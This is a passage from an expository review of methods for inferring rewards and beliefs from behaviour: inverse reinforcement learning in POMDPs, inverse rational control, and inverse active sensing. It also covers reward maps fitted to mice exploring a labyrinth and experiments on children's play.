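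We can still define the reward over beliefs if we give the two people richer ones. If each also has a belief about how quickly she is improving, the first expects to learn more from the next question than the second does. Expected information gain is then a function of each person's current beliefs, as it was for the player who was curious about the button in the box. But to use this reward, an observer has to know how each person thinks learning works, whereas the observer can calculate learning progress from the list of right and wrong answers alone.

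Visit counts are harder to replace in this way. People usually become more certain about a place as they visit it more, so counts and uncertainty are often correlated, as they were at the slot machines. But *Novelty is not surprise* points out that someone who seeks novelty will head for a rarely visited place even when she is sure how to get there. A woman may know exactly what is in her attic and her kitchen, yet find the attic more novel because she has been there only twice in ten years. A reward for reducing uncertainty about the two rooms gives her no reason to visit the attic.

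Modirshanechi and colleagues could calculate novelty from their records because nobody had been in the maze before, so every visit count started at zero. A recording made in someone's home may start years after the visits needed to calculate novelty, just as a recording may start after the present has been wrapped.

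## Inferring rewards from someone who sees only part of the world

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator, the person or animal whose behaviour the observer wants to explain, always sees the full world state. Without that assumption, the observer has to infer both what the demonstrator wanted and what the demonstrator believed from a single record of behaviour. An experimenter who builds a maze knows what each participant has seen of it, but most observers know much less. A film of a woman crossing a room, for example, doesn't record what she expected to find on the other side or what she learned when she got there.

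### Working out what the demonstrator believed

Inferring rewards is easiest when the observer knows what the demonstrator saw and how the world works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended IRL to POMDPs under these conditions. One of its motivating examples is a spoken dialogue system. Engineers can estimate from recorded conversations how users respond and how often the system mishears them, but not how heavily to penalize a clarifying question relative to a failed conversation. They usually adjust that balance by hand until the system behaves well.

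The observer knows the demonstrator's initial belief and everything else about the POMDP except its reward, and has a record of the demonstrator's actions and observations. The observer uses Bayes' rule to compute the demonstrator's belief at every step, then guesses feature weights and repeatedly corrects them, as in ordinary IRL. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the observer averages each feature over the belief and must find the best policy for a POMDP after every guess. The observer chooses each new set of weights so that the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible, and stops when a policy comes close to the demonstrator's.

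Comparing the demonstrator's policy with alternatives is harder in a POMDP than in an MDP, because a POMDP policy has to assign an action to each of infinitely many beliefs, whereas an MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. In a second version of the problem, the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, drawn as a diagram in which each node is an action and each arrow is an observation. The best policy for the tiger problem needs five nodes, and checking it against every policy that departs from it for one step takes 375 comparisons.

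In another test problem, Heaven/Hell, the agent has to visit a priest to find out which of two places is heaven. Here the same check would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. Choi and Kim used a theorem from Kaelbling and colleagues to cut these numbers to 39 and 3,260. In four of their five test problems, including these two, an agent that maximised the inferred reward earned as much true reward as the demonstrator.

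That result doesn't mean the inferred reward was the true one. In the tiger problem, Choi and Kim show that lowering the reward for the safe door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged, while raising the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05, a slightly smaller adjustment, changes it.

The reward for listening can vary widely without changing behaviour. In this version of the problem, the discount factor is 0.75, and the best policy is to listen until the growls from one side lead by two and then open the other door. Solving the value equations shows that this policy stays optimal for any reward per listen between about −17.3 and +3.04. A demonstrator who hates listening can therefore behave exactly like one who mildly enjoys it, and knowing their beliefs at every step doesn't distinguish them. To choose among the possible rewards, Choi and Kim prefer ones that are zero for most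 states and actions and that make the demonstrator's policy clearly better than the alternatives.

Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, also start from reconstructed beliefs, but their method can handle tens of thousands of states, while earlier methods handled tens. They point out that rewards on states describe some tasks poorly, such as monitoring several places in a set order. They write such requirements as separate logical formulas instead of letting the reward depend on history, and the learned policy must satisfy these formulas with a given probability.

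The accuracy of a reconstructed belief depends on the model used to reconstruct it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a setting where people compare pairs of recorded behaviours and the observer fits a reward to features of the reconstructed beliefs. It traces how errors in the model distort those features, and through them the reward. For example, suppose a woman at the tiger's doors hears the correct side only 70% of the time and opens a door once she is about 97% sure. She needs to hear four more growls from one side than from the other. An observer who assumes she hears correctly 85% of the time would think she was that sure at a lead of two, and when she kept listening, he would conclude that she enjoys listening.

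### Demonstrators with their own idea of the world

One remedy is to infer the demonstrator's assumptions about the world along with her rewards. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) calls an agent rational if it does the best it can according to its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. An observer can then attribute a bad choice to a false assumption or to an unusual preference.

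They apply this idea to a foraging task used in neuroscience. Food appears and disappears in two closed boxes, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. Walking and pressing take effort, and the animal gets a small reward for resting in the middle, where it can groom itself. The observer records what the animal does and sees. He knows how the task is built, but not how quickly the animal thinks food comes and goes, or how much it minds walking and pressing.

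Wu and colleagues estimate these quantities by alternating between beliefs and parameters:

1. Guess the rates, rewards and costs in the animal's own model.
2. Under that guess, calculate how probable each belief was at each moment, given everything the animal saw and did.
3. Adjust the guess so that the animal's actions, and the changes in its beliefs, become more probable.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

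The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at an answer that is better than those nearby and not the best overall. To keep the calculation manageable, the observer divides the range of beliefs into a limited number of levels and assumes the animal chooses by the exponential rule, with a little noise.

Different combinations of assumptions and effort can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Suppose food stays in a box once it appears, and an animal opens the box every ten steps. The animal may think that an empty box refills with a probability of 0.1 per step, and open it when the chance of food reaches 65%. Or it may think that the probability is 0.2 but find opening the box more of an effort, and wait until the chance reaches 89%. Either way, it opens the box at step ten. A colour cue can separate the two explanations. Suppose the box shows a colour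 at step five that is three times as likely when food is present. Under the first explanation, the animal's belief that there is food rises from 41% to 68%, and it opens the box at once. Under the second, its belief rises from 67% to 86%, and it keeps waiting.

Dividing beliefs into levels becomes impractical when the agent moves smoothly through space. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019; appeared in 2020 with Minhae Kwon as first author) solve this by training neural networks in advance. The networks learn to act well in a family of tasks, one for each combination of rewards, noise levels and assumptions about how the world responds. The observer then searches the family for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable, without solving a new planning problem for every guess.

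Daptardar and colleagues tested their method on a virtual task in which a "firefly" flashes briefly and the agent has to stop close to where it was. The agent judges its own movement from the ground streaming past, so it grows less sure of its position relative to the firefly as it moves. In simulations, they recovered the agents' parameters about as accurately as the amount of data allowed, and their estimates of the agents' changing beliefs were close to the actual beliefs.

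Both methods were tested on simulated agents that were rational in the required sense. The methods also need to know or guess what the agent observed. When Daptardar and colleagues lack the agent's observations, they substitute the most probable observation for each state, which usually amounts to assuming that the agent saw correctly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an observer who doesn't even know how likely the agent is to receive each observation in each state.

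### Tracking a belief from the outside

An observer who can't know what the agent saw or heard can still consider every possibility. Suppose the observer knows that the tiger is on the left but can't hear the growls. After two growls, there is a 72% chance that the agent heard both from the left, which would make it 97% sure the tiger is there. There is a 2% chance that it heard both from the right, and a 26% chance that it heard one from each side, which would leave it at even odds. If the agent then listens a third time, the observer can infer that it must be at even odds, since otherwise it would have opened a door.

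Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, turn this reasoning into a general method for continuous movement. The observer records only the path of the agent or its body. He sees neither what the agent perceives nor the commands it sends to its muscles, and he has to supply the general form of the agent's costs, movements and senses, with some numbers left open. For each candidate set of numbers, he proceeds as follows:

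1. Work out how the agent would act on each belief, and how each observation would change its belief.
2. Start with a probability distribution over what the agent believes.
3. Predict the agent's next position and next belief together.
4. Score the candidate by how probable it made the position that the agent actually reached.
5. Use that position to revise the distribution over the agent's belief, and go on to the next step.

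Multiplying the scores gives the probability of the whole path, and the observer adjusts the numbers to make that probability as high as possible. He has to track the agent's belief because it takes both position and belief to determine what the agent is likely to do next.

Exact calculation is impossible for most movements, so Straub and colleagues replace curved relationships with straight lines near the recorded path, describe uncertainty with bell curves, and summarise the agent's belief by its average. They warn that the method will probably be inaccurate when a belief has more than one peak. A belief divided between two closed doors has two peaks, so their version of the method doesn't suit the tiger problem.

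They compared the method with a baseline that uses the exponential rule and assumes that the agent sees the full state. In each of four simulated tasks, they drew 100 sets of parameters and generated 50 paths from each. For an arm reaching towards a target, the median error was 11% of the true value with belief tracking and 93% with the baseline. For an agent walking to a target, the errors were 31% and 199%. The baseline was also at a disadvantage here because it requires the agent's commands, and only estimates of them were available.

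### A detour to the light

Straub and colleagues then asked whether an observer could explain a search for information correctly. They used a standard test called the light-dark domain, in which an agent moves across a flat space and perceives its own position better near a light. The perceived position is

y = x + σ |x₁ − 5| w

where x is the true position, x₁ is its horizontal part, the light is at x₁ = 5, and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With σ at 0.2, a reading taken five units from the light is typically off by a whole unit, while one taken a single unit away is off by 0.2. The agent wants to finish at a target p after 50 steps and minimises

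(x_T − p)² + Σ [½u² + c (x₁ − 5)²]

The first term is the squared distance from the target at the end, u is the effort of moving, and c measures how much the agent likes being near the light for its own sake. Both p and c are part of an ordinary reward over world states.

They simulated 100 paths of an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2. The agent did not value light, yet it first went towards the light, away from the target, and turned back once it knew better where it was. Both methods recovered the target from the paths alone. The method with belief tracking also gave values close to the true c and σ, so under its estimates the detour resulted from the agent's poor eyesight in the dark. The baseline got σ wrong, and under its estimates the agent made the detour because it wanted to be in that part of the room.

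The baseline could hardly have found the right explanation, because it assumes the agent always knows exactly where it is. Under that assumption, light is of no use to the agent, so the baseline can explain a visit to a lit place only by a reward for being there.

The same applies to any model of an agent that ignores its own uncertainty when it plans. Straub and colleagues show this with a second simulation, in which two agents have the same costs and both keep a running estimate of their position. One accounts for how uncertain it expects to be, while the other plans as if its estimate were exact.

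| How the agent plans | No liking for light (c = 0) | A liking for light (c > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| It allows for its own uncertainty | Goes to the light first | Goes to the light first |
| It treats its estimate as exact | Does not seek the light | Goes to the light first |

When the agent that treated its estimate as exact skipped the light, it stopped at more scattered positions around the target. A detour to the light therefore shows that this agent likes light. The same detour is much weaker evidence that the other agent likes light, because that agent's path hardly changed when it started to like light. An observer who doesn't know which kind of planner he is watching may explain the detour as either a liking for light or information-seeking.

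The results of the larger test in the paper's appendix are more mixed. Straub and colleagues drew 100 combinations of target, c and σ, and simulated 50 paths from each. The two methods estimated c about equally well, and the baseline was better at locating the target. But the baseline could not estimate σ at all, because it does not model noise in the agent's vision. The method with belief tracking estimated σ fairly accurately.

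This test did not include agents with no liking for the light, the case that matters most for curiosity, because c ranged from 0.01 to 1. Even 0.01 is a substantial liking. An agent that stayed five units from the light for 49 steps would incur a penalty of 12.25, more than the penalty for finishing three units from the target. The evidence that an observer who ignores beliefs will wrongly infer a liking for a place therefore comes from one combination of c and σ, though there is also a good theoretical reason to expect the mistake. Its frequency and severity among agents with little or no liking for light are still unknown.

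### What a doctor's tests reveal

People who order tests before making a decision leave a more explicit record, because each test is a separate act with a known result. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, infer priorities from such records. Their examples include doctors choosing diagnostic tests and recruiters choosing interviews. The decision-maker tries to minimise the sum of three penalties:

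- a penalty for a wrong decision, which may differ from one disease to another;
- a penalty for missing a deadline, such as the moment when a complication sets in;
- the price of each test, multiplied by how much the decision-maker minds it.

The chance of reaching the deadline may depend on both the disease and the test, so a more informative test can be worse if it is also riskier. Waiting also provides information, because each step without a complication is weak evidence against the diseases most likely to cause one.

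The observer sees the tests, their results and the final decision, and must know how reliable and risky each test is. The observer then calculates what a perfect Bayesian would have believed at each step and looks for penalties that make the recorded choices probable under the exponential rule. Jarrett and van der Schaar produce a sample of plausible answers instead of a single one, which suits a problem where a wide range of rewards may fit, as with the tiger's doors.

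In one simulation, a doctor decides whether a patient is free of conditions that would complicate surgery. The penalty is 0.75 for missing such a condition and 0.25 for a false alarm, so once she has finished testing, she should clear the patient only if the probability of a problem is below 25%. Jarrett and van der Schaar inferred penalties close to these from 300 simulated cases. In another simulation, they compared 300 cases from one hospital with 1,000 from other hospitals and detected that it secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease.

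They don't claim that doctors calculate this way, only that the penalties describe what a doctor's choices amount to, whatever her reasoning. In a third example, the simulated agent looked only one step ahead and required more certainty for one diagnosis than for the other. The observer still modelled it as a far-sighted planner, and so inferred a heavier penalty for missing one of the diseases. The inferred penalties are a reasonable summary of which diseases a clinic in effect treats as important, but they are less useful for explaining why the doctor ordered another test, because they represent a limit on her planning as a preference.

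### People as observers

People make inferences like these about each other all the time. Chris Baker and colleagues studied how they do it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). Participants watched an animated student look for lunch on a campus with two parking places for food trucks, one of them hidden behind a building. In the best-known example, the student sees a Korean truck, walks past it to look round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought he might find a Mexican truck round the corner, although none appears in the scene.

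Baker and colleagues modelled this judgement as inference in a POMDP. The student has a reward for each kind of food and a penalty for walking, and the model infers his beliefs and desires together. It matched people's ratings better than a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were.

The student's desire and belief have to be inferred together because what we conclude about one depends on the other. Suppose Korean food is worth 6 to him, and each walk round the corner or back subtracts 1. If Mexican food is worth 10, he should look only if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance of finding it. If it is worth 20, a chance of about 13% is enough. Looking round the corner therefore suggests a strong desire for Mexican food, a fairly confident belief that it is there, or some of both.

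The student's search is also a case of instrumental information-seeking, since people explain it by the student's wish for lunch. Models of this kind are called Bayesian theory of mind. Wu and colleagues describe their method as closest to this work, but note that the earlier models assumed hidden facts stay fixed until the agent sees them, whereas the food in the boxes in their task comes and goes unseen.

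People can also recognise what someone is trying to find out. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions* (2023), Sholei Croom, Hanbei Zhou and Chaz Firestone filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to discover either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people who watched the videos could tell which question each volunteer was trying to answer, even when the box held the same contents for both questions.

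Their observers identified the question someone was trying to answer, which a list of rewards for places and acts leaves out. A belief-based reward can represent it, for example as a reward for being less uncertain about the number of objects, whatever their shape. However, the volunteers were playing a game in which they had to give an answer, so the information had a use. The experiments therefore show that people can tell what someone wants to know, but not whether they can tell if that person wants to know it for its own sake.

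### Searches that serve no purpose

Most of the formal methods include beliefs in the demonstrator's planning but not in her reward. She may be rewarded for getting food, stopping near a firefly, reaching a target or avoiding a wrong diagnosis, and her beliefs only determine how she pursues that reward. This can explain a detour to a priest or a light, but no fixed reward over world states and actions would make someone pay to learn a lottery result she can't use and then lose interest once she knows it.

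An observer who applies such a method to a curious person can still infer the wrong reward. Suppose the agent in the light-dark domain has no target and goes to the light only because it wants to know where it is. In the model used by Straub and colleagues, an agent without a target gains nothing from a better view, so the observer can explain the walk only by a positive c. Although he has tracked the agent's belief correctly at every step, he wrongly concludes, as the baseline does, that the agent likes the light.

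Other methods would misread curiosity differently. Jarrett and van der Schaar don't allow negative weights on the cost of a test, so if a doctor orders one more test out of interest after making up her mind, the best available explanation is that tests cost her almost nothing and her choices are noisy. Inverse rational control lets the observer infer that the subject holds false assumptions. If an animal keeps inspecting a box that it can never open, the observer can suppose that it wrongly expects to open the box later. This helps to explain real mistakes, but it also makes it easier to misread curiosity as the result of a false assumption.

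Jarrett and van der Schaar's framework does allow for a rival explanation. An observer can check whether a doctor's choices are better explained by optimal planning or by a rule of choosing the most informative test. However, the simulated agents in their examples either plan optimally or look one step ahead.

A later survey of the field, *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021), lists the main kinds of planner, including one whose reward depends on its own belief, as in a ρ-POMDP. Its list of methods for inferring rewards from behaviour has no entry for that planner. *RLAF* (2025) describes a learned reward that takes the agent's belief as an input and adds a bonus for information. But its training signal comes from an automaton, a formal description of the task, rather than from a person's behaviour, and the designers added the bonus themselves instead of inferring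 it.

Bennett and colleagues came closer to inferring curiosity itself in their lottery experiments, because they estimated how strongly each participant disliked uncertainty. Their task made this easier, since the cards on the screen determined what a participant should believe and the lottery's design made the information useless. Someone watching a person at home has to infer her beliefs and her curiosity at the same time, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. For example, suppose the player who wonders which box holds the button gives up 1 unit of reward for each look, considers one look at a time, and stops when one box leads by two. If each look is right 80% of the time, a nat of information must be worth at least 8 to her. If each look is right only 70% of the time, it must be worth at least 14. An observer therefore can't tell how curious she is from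 this behaviour without knowing how well she can see through the pane.

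## Reward maps inferred from exploring mice

For *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues filmed mice exploring a laboratory maze. Four later papers used the recordings to infer rewards. Each relaxed the assumption of a single fixed reward in a different way, and each found a pattern that its authors labelled exploration. These patterns could reflect curiosity or behaviour that the rest of the model did not explain.

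### A night in the labyrinth

The maze is a set of dark, branching corridors with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in all. Each mouse could enter freely from its cage for seven hours while an infrared camera filmed from below. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at a port in one dead end, which gave a drop at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had water in the cage and got none from the port. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded one of these because it hardly entered the maze.

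After about ten drinks, the thirsty mice often walked straight from the entrance to the water port. But after drinking, they wandered into the rest of the maze about 90% of the time. Rosenberg and colleagues count all time in the maze as exploration, except time spent on a direct path to the port or the exit. By this measure, the thirsty mice explored for 84% of their time and the others for 95%.

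The mice needed about 83 visits to see half of the dead ends, compared with 32 for a perfect searcher and about 139 for one that turned at random. Most of the mice's efficiency came from simple turning habits: they seldom turned back, tended to alternate left and right, and slightly preferred side branches. A simulated mouse with only these habits, described by four numbers, and no memory beyond its last move was 87% as efficient as a real one. The four numbers were nearly the same in every mouse, whether or not it was thirsty.

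### Maps with drifting weights

The simplest model gives each node a fixed reward, r(s), and assumes that the mouse chooses by the exponential rule. It can assign rewards to both the port and the exit, but it cannot explain why a mouse at the same junction heads for the port early in a trip and for the exit later.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change over time:

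rₜ(s) = α₁(t) u₁(s) + α₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Each u is a map that assigns a reward to every node, and each α is the weight of that map at time t. At each step, every weight changes by a small random amount. For a trip of 20 one-second steps, a separate reward for every node at every step would take 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights take 294.

Ashwood and colleagues picked about 200 similar trips from each group of mice, fitted the model to 80% of them, and tested it on the rest. For the thirsty mice, they found a "water" map, whose weight started high, and a "home" map, which took over after about six seconds. For the mice with free water, they found a "home" map and an "explore" map, which has rewards at many nodes, including a large one near the entrance, and a strong penalty at home. In both groups, the model predicted the held-out choices much better than two methods with a fixed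 reward.

The data determine the total reward better than they determine the separate maps. Suppose one map gives 1 to every node except home and the other gives 1 to home alone. We could replace the first map with the first minus the second, replace the second with the sum of the original two, divide both by √2, and mix the weights in the same way. The total reward at every moment would stay the same, as would the method's penalties on large maps and fast-changing weights. But the first map would now penalize home, and the second would be flat. The penalty for home in the "explore" map may therefore come from how the method happened to divide the total. The total is safer evidence, and in it the reward for home rises much faster during a trip than the reward for other nodes.

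### Maps that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argue that animals switch between goals abruptly. In their model, the mouse has one intention z at a time, each with its own reward:

rₜ(s, a) = r_z(t)(s, a)

In Zhu and colleagues' model, the probability of the next intention depends only on the current one. They found two intentions in each group of mice, which they named "thirsty" and "tired" in the thirsty mice and "exploring" and "tired" in the others. The model predicted held-out choices better than dynamic IRL in both groups, which they take as evidence that goals change in steps. But in a simulated test, their model did better even when both methods had only one map, so some of the advantage may come from how it fits rewards.

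Two of their results also make the exploration label less secure. Adding maps did not improve dynamic IRL for the mice with free water, although Ashwood and colleagues had found that two maps were best for that group. The "exploring" intention was more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to continue. It therefore lasted fewer than two steps on average, although exploration filled 95% of these animals' time in the maze.

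Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, add a short memory. In their model, called SWIRL, the reward depends on the current node and the one before it:

rₜ = r_z(t)(sₜ, sₜ₋₁)

The next intention also depends on where the mouse is. Including the previous node in the state gives 127² = 16,129 combinations. Ke and colleagues fitted the model to the thirsty mice only, but used 238 stretches of 500 steps instead of selected short trips. They found "water", "home" and "explore" maps. In the "water" map, arriving at the port has a reward of 1.0, staying there 0.7 and leaving 0.9. These values make sense because the port then gives nothing for 90 seconds. The "explore" map has high rewards across the maze except at home and at the port.

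SWIRL predicted held-out behaviour better when it included the previous node as well as the current one, and better still with a memory of three or four nodes. The improvement could reflect a habit of not turning back rather than motives that depend on the mouse's past. A model needs the previous node to represent that habit, because the current node alone doesn't indicate which way the mouse came.

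Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker's *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) uses the same reward equation as Zhu and colleagues, but sets the probability of each intention with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the path so far. Their model, PRISM, found the same three kinds of map as SWIRL in the same 238 stretches. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data, where 0 would be perfect prediction, was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for their method with a single map. If these are natural logarithms averaged over steps, the three models typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, 48% and 42%.

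The comparison with SWIRL may be unfair. At each step, PRISM's network receives the very move the model is supposed to predict, and Sheng and colleagues do not say whether the test score uses it. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that always turns left and another that always turns right. A network that receives the turn as input can pick the matching intention every time and score 0, while a forecast made without that input would score ln ½, or about −0.69. SWIRL's score avoids this problem because it weights the intentions using only earlier moves.

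| Method | Maps for thirsty mice | Maps for mice with free water | Held-out fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed map | One | One | −0.87 (thirsty mice) |
| Dynamic IRL | Water, home | Explore, home | Better than a fixed map (shown in graphs) |
| Switching intentions | Thirsty, tired | Exploring, tired | Better than dynamic IRL (shown in graphs) |
| SWIRL | Water, home, explore | Not fitted | −0.73 |
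| PRISM | Water, home, explore | Not fitted | −0.65 |

With the first two methods that used several maps, exploration appeared only in the mice with free water. With SWIRL and PRISM, it appeared in the thirsty mice too. The difference most likely comes from the choice of data. Ashwood and colleagues grouped trips by similarity, and runs to the port and back resemble each other much more than wandering trips do. Ke and colleagues kept the long recordings, in which thirsty mice mostly wandered, so their model needed a map for wandering.

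### Curiosity or leftovers

If SWIRL's "explore" map were perfectly even apart from home and the port, subtracting the common value from every node would leave only penalties at those two nodes. This would not change the predicted behaviour. The map would then describe a mouse that is not going home or going for water, which is also how Rosenberg and colleagues define exploration. Away from the two penalties, a mouse with this reward would move almost at random, so it would search less efficiently than real mice do.

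PRISM's "explore" map has more structure. Its preferred moves lead to nodes around the edge of the maze, with no dominant target and less confidence than in the other maps. But a mouse can favor the edge without a reward there. The real mice with free water visited the outermost dead ends 2.2 times as often as the innermost ones. For the simulated mouse, which had four turning habits and no reward for any place, the ratio was 1.97.

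The number of maps is also partly the researcher's choice. When Ke and colleagues allowed a fourth intention, the model mainly split "explore" into two similar maps. PRISM's score kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, reaching −0.52 with six, but they chose three because the task has two obvious goals, water and home, with exploration as the third. If a flexible model has one more map than there are known goals, the extra map will fit whatever the others fit badly, which could include several motives.

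A better fit doesn't show that the extra map represents a motive, either. In PRISM and in the model of Zhu and colleagues, the reward can depend on the action as well as the node, so a single map can reproduce any fixed set of turning frequencies. Rosenberg and colleagues fitted a model with no rewards, which predicts each turn from the last few nodes. It reduced the uncertainty about a turn from 1.58 bits to 1.24, or 0.86 nats. That figure covers only junctions during exploration and leaves out easy predictions, such as a mouse turning round in a dead end, so it can't be compared with PRISM's −0.65. Testing the models on the same steps would show whether the reward maps predict exploration any better than the model without rewards.

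A mouse that moves through the maze by habit may still have entered out of curiosity. The mice with free water spent 44% of the night in the maze, although their cage had food, water and bedding. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling is rewarding in itself. But mice also napped in the maze, and some fled into it when the experimenter lifted the cage lid, so they may have just liked being in tunnels, which an ordinary reward for places could represent.

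### Does the reward fall where the mouse has been?

A liking for tunnels should stay much the same from visit to visit, while curiosity about a place should fade once the mouse knows it. An observer could look for this fading by adding the 1/√n visit-count bonus, with an adjustable weight, to the "explore" map. A typical mouse made about 15,000 moves in a night, or 118 per node, so by morning the bonus at an average node would be 9% of its value on the first visit.

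The mice's exploration faded much less than that. The thirsty mice spent 92% of their time in the maze exploring at the start of the night and still spent 75% at the end, and the mice with free water also kept exploring until the end. A bonus for rarely visited places may explain why the mice explored in the first hour, but it isn't enough on its own to explain why they were still exploring in the seventh.

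None of the models fitted to these mice can show whether reward fades at particular places. In dynamic IRL, a change in weight raises or lowers a whole map, so reducing the reward at one visited dead end but not at its neighbour would require a separate map. SWIRL's longest memory is four nodes, but a mouse typically makes 450 turning decisions before it has seen half of the dead ends. PRISM's network may have a longer memory, but that memory only determines which fixed map applies. Ashwood and colleagues also left out each mouse's first 25 or so trips, when the maze was newest and curiosity about it should have been strongest.

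Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice were most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage, and that the rate of re-entry fell to a quarter of its initial level over the next minute. Theories that treat curiosity as a need like hunger, which exploring satisfies for a while, predict the opposite: a mouse should be least eager to re-enter just after leaving the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the mice may have returned to the cage only to check that the way home was still open, or that the cage seemed dullest just after the maze. They propose testing this by shutting mice out of the maze for some hours to see whether they explore more afterwards.

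Another test would be to put a new texture in one dead end during the night. A curious mouse should visit that dead end more often for a while and then lose interest. If turning habits or a liking for tunnels explained the mouse's movements instead, the new texture should not cause a burst of visits.

### What the mice knew about the maze

All of these methods model the maze as an MDP, so they assume that the mouse already knows its layout. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that SWIRL does not model beliefs. They use recently visited nodes as a partial substitute and suggest extending the method to POMDPs.

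The mice's knowledge changed during the night. One thirsty mouse found the port after 75 seconds, but at first it reached the port by long direct routes no more often than expected by chance. After 2,070 seconds, such routes suddenly became five times as frequent, while the mouse kept drinking at the same rate. Rosenberg and colleagues saw similar jumps in at least five of the ten thirsty mice. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) studied mice in a different, three-dimensional maze. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings. A mouse could be exploring to build such a model, but a reward map over nodes cannot represent that aim.

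Whether exploration is instrumental also depends on what the mouse believes. A thirsty mouse at an empty port has good reason to look for another if it thinks one might exist. That belief would be reasonable, since Rosenberg and colleagues later installed three ports and mice soon found them all. The mice with free water are better candidates for curiosity in the strict sense, although they too might have been looking for food, danger or another way out.

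These recordings would be better suited than most to a model that includes the mouse's beliefs. The mice had never been in a maze before, the camera recorded every visit from the first, and in the dark a mouse has to go to a dead end to find out much about it. An observer could assume that each mouse starts out not knowing the layout, update the mouse's modeled beliefs after every move, and estimate a reward for information gain alongside the rewards for water and home.

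The result would depend on whether the mouse expects the maze to stay the same. If it does, it has little left to learn after a few hours, and the model would predict that exploration almost stops. If the mouse instead thinks that each dead end has a 1% chance per minute of changing, it should put the chance that a dead end has changed at 10% ten minutes after a visit and 45% after an hour. Its uncertainty grows back between visits, so a curious mouse would keep exploring all night. It would also prefer the dead ends it had visited least recently, and an observer could check for that preference in the existing recordings, after allowing for the turning habits.

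## Inferring motives from play

A mouse in a labyrinth chooses only where to go, while a girl playing with blocks also chooses what to try to do, and she can change her mind at any moment. She may build half a tower and abandon it, drop one block from the table six times, and then slowly carry the rest across the room on her head. An observer looking for a fixed reward could easily misread her behavior and conclude that the tower had no value to her, that she likes blocks to be on the floor, and that she doesn't know how to carry things.

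### Goals that players invent

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether young children make needless effort when they play. One room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. Another had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. Thirty-eight four- and five-year-olds visited both rooms. In one, the experimenter asked for help fetching something, and in the other she suggested playing a game to get it.

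Every child came back with a pencil or the stickers. When helping, 82% took the easy way, but when playing, 66% took a harder one. The difference was largest with the stickers, where 12 of 19 players walked the spiral or made the trip harder in some other way, and none of the 19 helpers did. With the pencils, 13 of 19 players and 7 of 19 helpers reached for the wall, a difference that chance could explain.

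Noise is a poor explanation for the spiral. If the stickers are worth 10, the straight walk subtracts 2 and the spiral subtracts 12, the exponential rule with σ at 1 predicts that a child will choose the spiral about once in 22,000 trips. The observer could raise σ until the rule predicts almost random choices, but the children's movements were not random. Of the 12 players who avoided the straight route, 11 kept to the spiral to within a footstep, so they pursued their goal efficiently after making it harder.

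A reward for stepping on the dots would explain the players' behavior but not that of the helpers, who had the same dots in front of them. The methods that assigned several reward maps to mice could use one map for helping and another for playing. But six players went round the spiral twice, and one went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before starting again. A reward that depends only on where a child stands and what she holds cannot specify two laps, because she is in the same state after the first lap as after the second. The state would need to include a lap count, and another child's game might require a different addition.

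A reward for information doesn't explain the laps either, since there was nothing to learn from the spiral. *Explore, Exploit, Create* criticises models of play for assuming that children explore in order to represent the world accurately, and proposes that humans often play by creating new goals. *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search*, an earlier summary of Chu and Schulz's experiments, treats needless costs and arbitrary rewards as a defining feature of human play.

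Chu and Schulz also report that children went to needless effort in search games, but curiosity could explain this. In one game, children chose whether to play hide-and-seek with one drawer or twelve. A child who finds a ball hidden in one of twelve equally likely drawers gains 3.6 bits of information, but with only one drawer there is nothing to find out. A child who enjoys finding things out would therefore choose twelve drawers, and so would a child who enjoys making a task harder.

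### The same toy after different evidence

To show that play depends on what a child knows, an experimenter has to keep the toy the same and vary the evidence. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) did this in *Serious fun* with 64 preschoolers and a red box with two levers. The levers raised a toy duck and a straw puppet through a slit in the top, and the outside of the box didn't show which lever moved which.

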